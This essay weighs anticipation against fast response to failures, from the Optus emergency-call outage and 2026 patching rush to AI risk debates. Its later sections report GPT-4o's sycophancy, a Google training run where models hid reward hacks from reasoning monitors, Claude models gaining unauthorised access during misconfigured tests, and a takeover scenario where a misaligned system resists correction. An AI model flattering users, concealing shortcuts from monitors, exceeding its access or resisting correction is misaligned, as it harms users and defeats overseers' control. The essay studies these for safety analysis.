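Accounts differ on how many deaths were linked to the outage. The first reports linked it to four, according to Information Age. Chisholm, a senior government official, gave the number as three in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, and Newell reported two in *Optus triple-0 failure* after the review came out. None of these accounts establishes whether an ambulance would have saved the people who died.

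| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:30 AM | Engineers isolate the equipment |
| Minutes later | A first alert goes off, and Nokia puts it down to the planned work |
| About half an hour later | After a second alert, Optus asks Nokia whether the work is responsible, but nobody investigates |
| 10:13 AM | The first of five customers tells Optus that 000 is not working |
| 1:31 PM | South Australia's ambulance service tells Optus |
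| 1:51 PM | Optus declares a major incident |
| 2:20 PM | Optus tells Nokia to reconnect the equipment, and calls work again within minutes |

Optus ordered the remedy 49 minutes after the ambulance service contacted it. If it had acted as quickly on the first alert, about 30 calls would have failed instead of 455, assuming the failed calls were spread evenly over the day. This is strong evidence for the value of early detection, but any of those 30 callers might have been dying, and restoring the service later would not have helped them.

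Optus missed other chances to catch the failure besides the alerts. Its chief executive said the company did not specifically monitor whether emergency calls got through, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. It had only national totals, which hid a failure in part of the country. When customers complained, call centre staff followed a script that had them check whether the caller was in immediate danger, then look for a fault in the phone or the local network.

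As a backup, a phone that cannot use its own network for an emergency call should switch to another company's, but only 66 calls got through that way. Optus had cut the time a phone keeps trying to connect from up to 600 seconds to 10, to help certain Google phones that had trouble reaching 000. The review found that the shorter time seemed to make switching less likely. Both this setting and the decision to isolate the equipment were safety measures that contributed to a failure, as Waymo's confirmation requests were.

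Schott blamed the outage on a lack of care and discipline. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), Lorin Hochstein called this hindsight bias. He pointed out that the engineer who did the work had correctly followed a procedure reviewed by three colleagues, and that alerts during planned work are often ambiguous. He is probably right that blaming the engineers won't prevent the next outage. But a company can require a test call to 000 whenever an alert goes off during work on equipment that carries emergency calls. The test takes a minute, and it means nobody has to judge whether an ambiguous alert matters.

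Optus has since expanded its automated call testing and set up a team to monitor emergency calls constantly, according to The Nightly's *Singtel flags Optus minority stake sale as telco faces pressure*. In July 2026 Australia's communications regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches. Optus could have to pay up to about A$251 million, since the maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach.

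### The rush to fix software in 2026

The theft of a database also can't be undone, because the thieves keep their copy after engineers shut them out. Security teams therefore try to find and fix flaws before attackers use them. In 2026, AI tools made flaws much easier to find, which left teams with far more to fix.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by 13 November. A separate count, CVE.ICU, had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributed most of the increase to AI-assisted searches for flaws.

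Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws, a share that VulnCheck says has stayed stable. Poireault (2026) reported in July, in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, that the share was about 1% for flaws discovered by AI. But the number of published flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has doubled too, to about 1,400 so far in 2026. Google counts far fewer exploited flaws, but its count is also rising, with 141 from January to August compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026) in *Google*.

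A team that can install 100 fixes a month but now receives 200 will be 1,200 behind after a year. It has to choose which to install first, and Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that severity scores are a poor guide unless the team also considers which flaws attackers are using and which of its systems attackers can reach. If the team could identify the 1.4% perfectly, only about three of the 200 fixes each month would be urgent. In practice it has to guess which ones they are, so the search for flaws has created another forecasting problem.

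Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Google's researchers think attackers may now be using AI to do this faster. Finding a flaw first therefore gives defenders only a head start, which they lose if they install the fix too slowly.

Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, show how short the head start can be. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that security researchers found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. The flaws let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. Decipher's *Critical PHP Flaws Disclosed, Patches Out Now* (2026) lists versions 5 to 8 as affected. Version 5 came out in 2004, so the flaws may have existed for more than 20 years.

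PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October, but Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). Several security companies also saw attempts before the fixes (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, 2026). Someone published a working attack that week, and security agencies told operators to install the fix at once or take their systems offline (Kelly, *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, 2026).

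Many operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell if it had been installed. An up-to-date list of the software on each server would have saved them that time, and a company can make one without knowing which program will need an urgent fix.

The defenders seem to have done well at first. By 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. This gives some support to both anticipation and fast response, since auditors found the flaws and operators then hurried to install the fixes.

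A fix rushed out without testing may break something. In November 2026 the US National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, had an outage. The US director of national intelligence attributed it to urgent patching, according to an Associated Press report that month.

Suppose an untested security fix has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million outage, an expected loss of $50,000. A company could avoid this by testing the fix on a few servers for a day. If attackers are already using the flaw, and the delay carries a 0.5% chance of a $20 million break-in, waiting has an expected loss of $100,000, so the company should install the fix at once. If attackers are a tenth as likely to use the flaw that day, the expected loss from waiting falls to $10,000, and the company should test first. Attackers never exploit most flaws, so rushing every fix would probably do more harm than good.

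### When response can be the main defence

A company can rely mainly on response if harm grows slowly, becomes visible early, stays contained and can be reversed. These conditions describe the harm, so engineers can check them without knowing what will cause the next failure.

Whether damage builds slowly depends on how fast people can respond to it. If Knight could have survived a loss of $50 million, its staff had about five minutes to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the trading. Cloudflare's engineers needed more than two hours just to understand their outage in November 2025. When people need much more time than they have, the system is tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, and only an automatic safeguard can act soon enough.

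Some failures give no early sign. A security certificate, which proves that a website is genuine, stops being valid at a fixed moment. One expired at Google in December 2025 and stopped many programmers from building their software. Surfing Complexity explains that such a failure hits every user at once, with no gradual rise in errors beforehand and no way to expose only a few users first. Google had automated the renewal, but it failed without notifying anyone, and the people who responded had little experience with certificates. Response is a poor main defence here, even though the damage is easy to reverse. Anticipation takes little effort, because the expiry date is written in the certificate.

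| | Grows slowly? | Shows early? | Stays contained? | Can be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty web page sent to 1% of users | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| Expired certificate | No | No | No | Yes |
| Knight Capital | No | Yes, in emails nobody read | No | No |
| CrowdStrike | No | No | No | Yes, but often by hand |
| Optus | Yes | Yes, but nobody investigated | Partly, to some regions | The service, but not the deaths |
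| Stolen data | Often no | Often no | No | No |

Only the faulty web page nearly meets all four conditions, because engineers limited the release and kept the old version ready. Engineers have to design containment and reversibility before a failure. CrowdStrike now releases its rule files in stages and lets customers decide when to install them. Knight could have connected its $2 million limit to the router. Its engineers could have seen that a runaway router could bankrupt the firm without predicting that the cause would be a forgotten function on the eighth server.

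Reversing damage takes similar preparation. Engineers can keep backups and old versions that still work. They can also set up a computer to start without its most recent update after several crashes in a row, which might have spared many of CrowdStrike's customers from making repairs by hand.

No design can reverse a death or make a published secret private again, and some researchers fear that advanced AI could do irreversible harm on a much larger scale. When harm is irreversible, as in Allspaw's exception for data loss, response can limit how many people suffer but cannot replace prevention.

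Containment can also delay protection. When CrowdStrike sends a new rule to a few machines first, the rest wait longer to be protected against the attack that the rule detects. The company has to weigh that delay against the chance of crashing every machine at once, and the best length for each stage of the rollout may change as attackers get faster.

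## The same dispute over AI systems

Companies that release AI models also have to decide how much to find out beforehand and how much to leave to monitoring afterwards. Developers train a model on huge amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and they often learn what it can do only by trying it. Some writers conclude that companies and governments should invest in resilience, and others that nobody should build the most capable systems.

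### The case for resilience

After OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, Malcolm Murray, who works on AI risk management, argued in an essay that AI progress cannot be predicted and that risk management should therefore turn to resilience. OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25% of the problems in a very hard mathematics test, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Risk managers usually start by listing what could go wrong and estimating how likely it is, which is hard to do for a model whose abilities may surprise its own developers.

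But if nobody can predict the next model's abilities, nobody can predict whether people will be able to cope with them. Murray's conclusion also depends on the assumption that the surprises will be small enough to respond to.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended that premise in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. A new method becomes useful only after companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around those products, which took decades with electricity. In their view, the risks come mainly from using AI, so even very fast laboratory progress would leave people time to adapt.

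They add that safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes are most serious. Driverless cars took over two decades to develop because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe enough to allow the next. Their example of Epic, a health software company, gives this claim less support. Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect an infection. Hospitals were using the tool on patients before outsiders exposed this fault, and a reviewer could have found it by asking which facts would be known when the tool made its prediction.

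For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the overall approach. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that policymakers will have to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee, without "the false comfort of prediction". They also argue that restricting powerful models to a few companies would create single points of failure. Wildavsky made a similar argument for keeping several sources of energy.

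A critic replied that AI models develop abilities nobody planned, which makes AI different from earlier technologies and justifies restrictions on what companies can release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* answers that governments can improve resilience without the power to restrict releases. But the essay also discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. If they remain reluctant, rejecting restrictions could leave society without either restrictions or improved resilience.

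OpenAI calls its version of the case iterative deployment. It releases a series of increasingly capable models so that people can get used to each one and the company can learn from real use while the stakes are lower. But it wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it tests extensively before launch for the severe risks it knows about, such as help with biological weapons, and relies more on real use to reveal subtle problems.

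Iterative deployment resembles a staged rollout, but it limits how much more capable each model is than the last, while a staged rollout limits how many people a bad version can reach. A new model may still reach every user within days. Iterative deployment is safe only if no single step produces a model that can do more damage than people can contain.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on the first serious failure

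Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute deny that people can count on this. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers do not choose a model's aims directly. Training rewards certain behaviour, and many different aims could produce that behaviour during training but lead to different behaviour later. A system with aims its developers did not intend is called misaligned.

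A misaligned system that was much better than people at planning, science and persuasion could prevent anyone from correcting it, and would have a reason to, since correction would stop it from achieving its aims. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore divide the future into the time before such a system exists and the time after. Engineers can practise on weaker systems, but they can't find out whether their methods work on a system that could overpower them until they have built one. If the methods fail, there may be no survivors to study why.

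The authors compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach if something breaks after launch, and to running a nuclear reactor, where a reaction can build on itself faster than people can act. They recommend an international agreement to halt the development of such AI systems. Both the comparisons and the recommendation resemble Perrow's argument about tightly coupled systems.

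Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Murray that nobody can forecast the details, but they argue that the outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. When a beginner plays a strong chess program, nobody can say which moves the program will make, but the beginner will almost certainly lose. Predicting this kind of failure doesn't require a date or mechanism. However, chess programs have beaten people many thousands of times, whereas nobody has observed the kind of contest Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

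If they are right, a staged rollout offers little protection, because a system able to escape its developers' control could do as much damage from one data centre as from a hundred.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think such a system is coming in any form worth planning for. They consider the usual notion of superintelligence incoherent, and expect people and organisations to stay in control of even very advanced AI. They also warn that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree that danger arrives only as fast as people adopt AI, because the system they fear could act before it had any customers.

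Yudkowsky and Soares expect weak systems to remain correctable, so good behaviour from present models cannot refute their theory. This makes the theory hard to test, much like the claim that every organisation that survives a crisis must have been resilient. If engineers could reliably read a model's aims from its internal workings, they could look for misalignment without waiting to see what the model did. Until they can, the available evidence comes from smaller failures, which can at least show how well companies detect and reverse them.

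### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
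| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI recognises that something is wrong, and late that night changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI had run its usual checks. The automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, while others were more concerned with changes in its tone. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for the model discouraged it, but no test before launch measured it. Managers decided to rely on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions.

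The trial was a canary release, but it measured signs that users were pleased, such as a thumbs-up. Flattery pleases people, so the fault improved the score, and a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The training had a similar weakness. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers. It also made several other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but it initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. Like Waymo's jam, this was an emergent failure.

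The problem became apparent through use. OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and feedback and withdrew the update after widespread public complaints, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In *2nd May 2025*, the programmer Simon Willison compared the company's explanation to "a good outage postmortem". OpenAI's response also matched Google's advice to roll back first and diagnose afterwards.

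Advocates of resilience can fairly count OpenAI's rollback as a success, but the episode also supports anticipation. A simple test for sycophancy would be to ask the model the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and check whether the answer changes to match. After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would let testers' impressions block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

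The rollback restored the earlier model but could not undo what people had already done on the new version's advice. Nobody has published a count of people harmed. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If half of them had used the new version before OpenAI withdrew it, and it had led one in 100,000 of those to a decision they couldn't reverse, it would have harmed 2,500 people.

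### Google's accident with written reasoning

Users could see the flattery, but other faults are visible only to someone who checks how a model reached its answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score in training without properly doing the task.

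In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety &amp; Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

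Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the beginning, and that number then grew by 26%, as the signs of hacking did. The written reasoning would have left out about 11 of the 100 shortcuts at the beginning and 46 of the 126 at the end, so someone relying on it would have missed about four times as many. A team that only counted hacking terms would have been misled, because its count fell by more than half while the number of shortcuts grew.

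Google found this in a small run that was not part of any product. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Monitoring was weaker but not useless by the end of the first run, when the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

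The accident shows a problem with fast response that rarely arises in ordinary software. Trying to correct a trained model's bad behaviour can also remove the evidence of it, whereas fixing a bug at Cloudflare did not make the company's tests less accurate. Developers have to anticipate this and protect the evidence before they need it.

They may also not know how reliable the signal is. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that measures this ability did not yet exist.

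### What METR could and could not confirm

A failure can stay hidden for a long time even when the evidence is in a company's own files, as happened at Anthropic. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and connected it to the real internet.

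Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its models' work, but that search missed some of the relevant records. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. That is reassuring about those records, but seven months is a long time for an intrusion to go undetected, and an outside review helped the company find it.

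A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlighted Anthropic's disclosure of another problem it had noticed late, an 11-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the blogger was discussing, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Anthropic argued that misalignment its staff knew about, or that appeared only in certain situations, would probably be caught before it caused a catastrophe. It thought it very unlikely that a model had severe, undetected misalignment affecting everything it did, but only "somewhat likely" that such misalignment would be stopped if it existed. Anthropic's argument about this worst case therefore depends more on ruling out the danger in advance than on responding to it.

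Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

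Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The doubt about detection had already come up in March, when METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive its assessment of an earlier model was.

Sensitivity matters because an assessment that misses most dangerous models provides little reassurance when it finds nothing. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and an assessment rates 90% of safe models as low risk but also 70% of dangerous ones. A low rating then reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 8%. Researchers could measure sensitivity by deliberately training models with hidden faults and counting how many the assessors find. Even if the assessors found ten out of ten, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%, and more capable models might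 have faults that are harder to find.

Both sides can cite the finding that risk is low because capabilities are limited. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that an outside reviewer agreed present models are not catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this kind of safety disappears as models improve, and that the people responsible may not notice when it does. Anthropic itself acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

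### How much warning there will be

The two camps therefore disagree most about warning time. Much depends on whether AI speeds up the development of better AI, because the obstacles that slow adoption in a hospital may not slow a company that uses its own models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a critic's complaints about Anthropic, including that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Google, however, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, and said that people remained involved even though AI was automating some parts.

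Companies plan to take stronger precautions when their models reach certain thresholds, but they may not know when that happens. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If evaluators with that much access cannot be sure months later whether a threshold has been crossed, the precautions tied to it may start late.

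For most present uses of AI, fast response is still a reasonable main defence. A chatbot's faults usually do more harm the longer people use it, many are visible to users, and the company can restore an old version. The GPT-4o rollback worked for these reasons. Fast response is weaker when a fault gives no visible sign, as with the unmentioned shortcuts and many failures in AI cloud services, or when users act on bad advice in ways they cannot undo. It also depends on the company running the model itself, because a developer cannot recall every copy once people have downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

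The system that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would meet none of the conditions for relying on response, because it would act quickly, hide its intentions, spread beyond its developers' reach and cause irreversible harm. Wildavsky accepted that people must anticipate dangers they could not recover from, so an advocate of resilience could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what to do if such a system were close to being built. The failures described here don't show whether one is. They involved models that people could still switch off or retrain, and delays in detecting failures would matter far more if people could not do so.

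Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their forecast. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and say they don't know what comes after it. They expect people in that world to be better able to prepare for the next stage. Yudkowsky and Soares think it may be too late to prepare by then.
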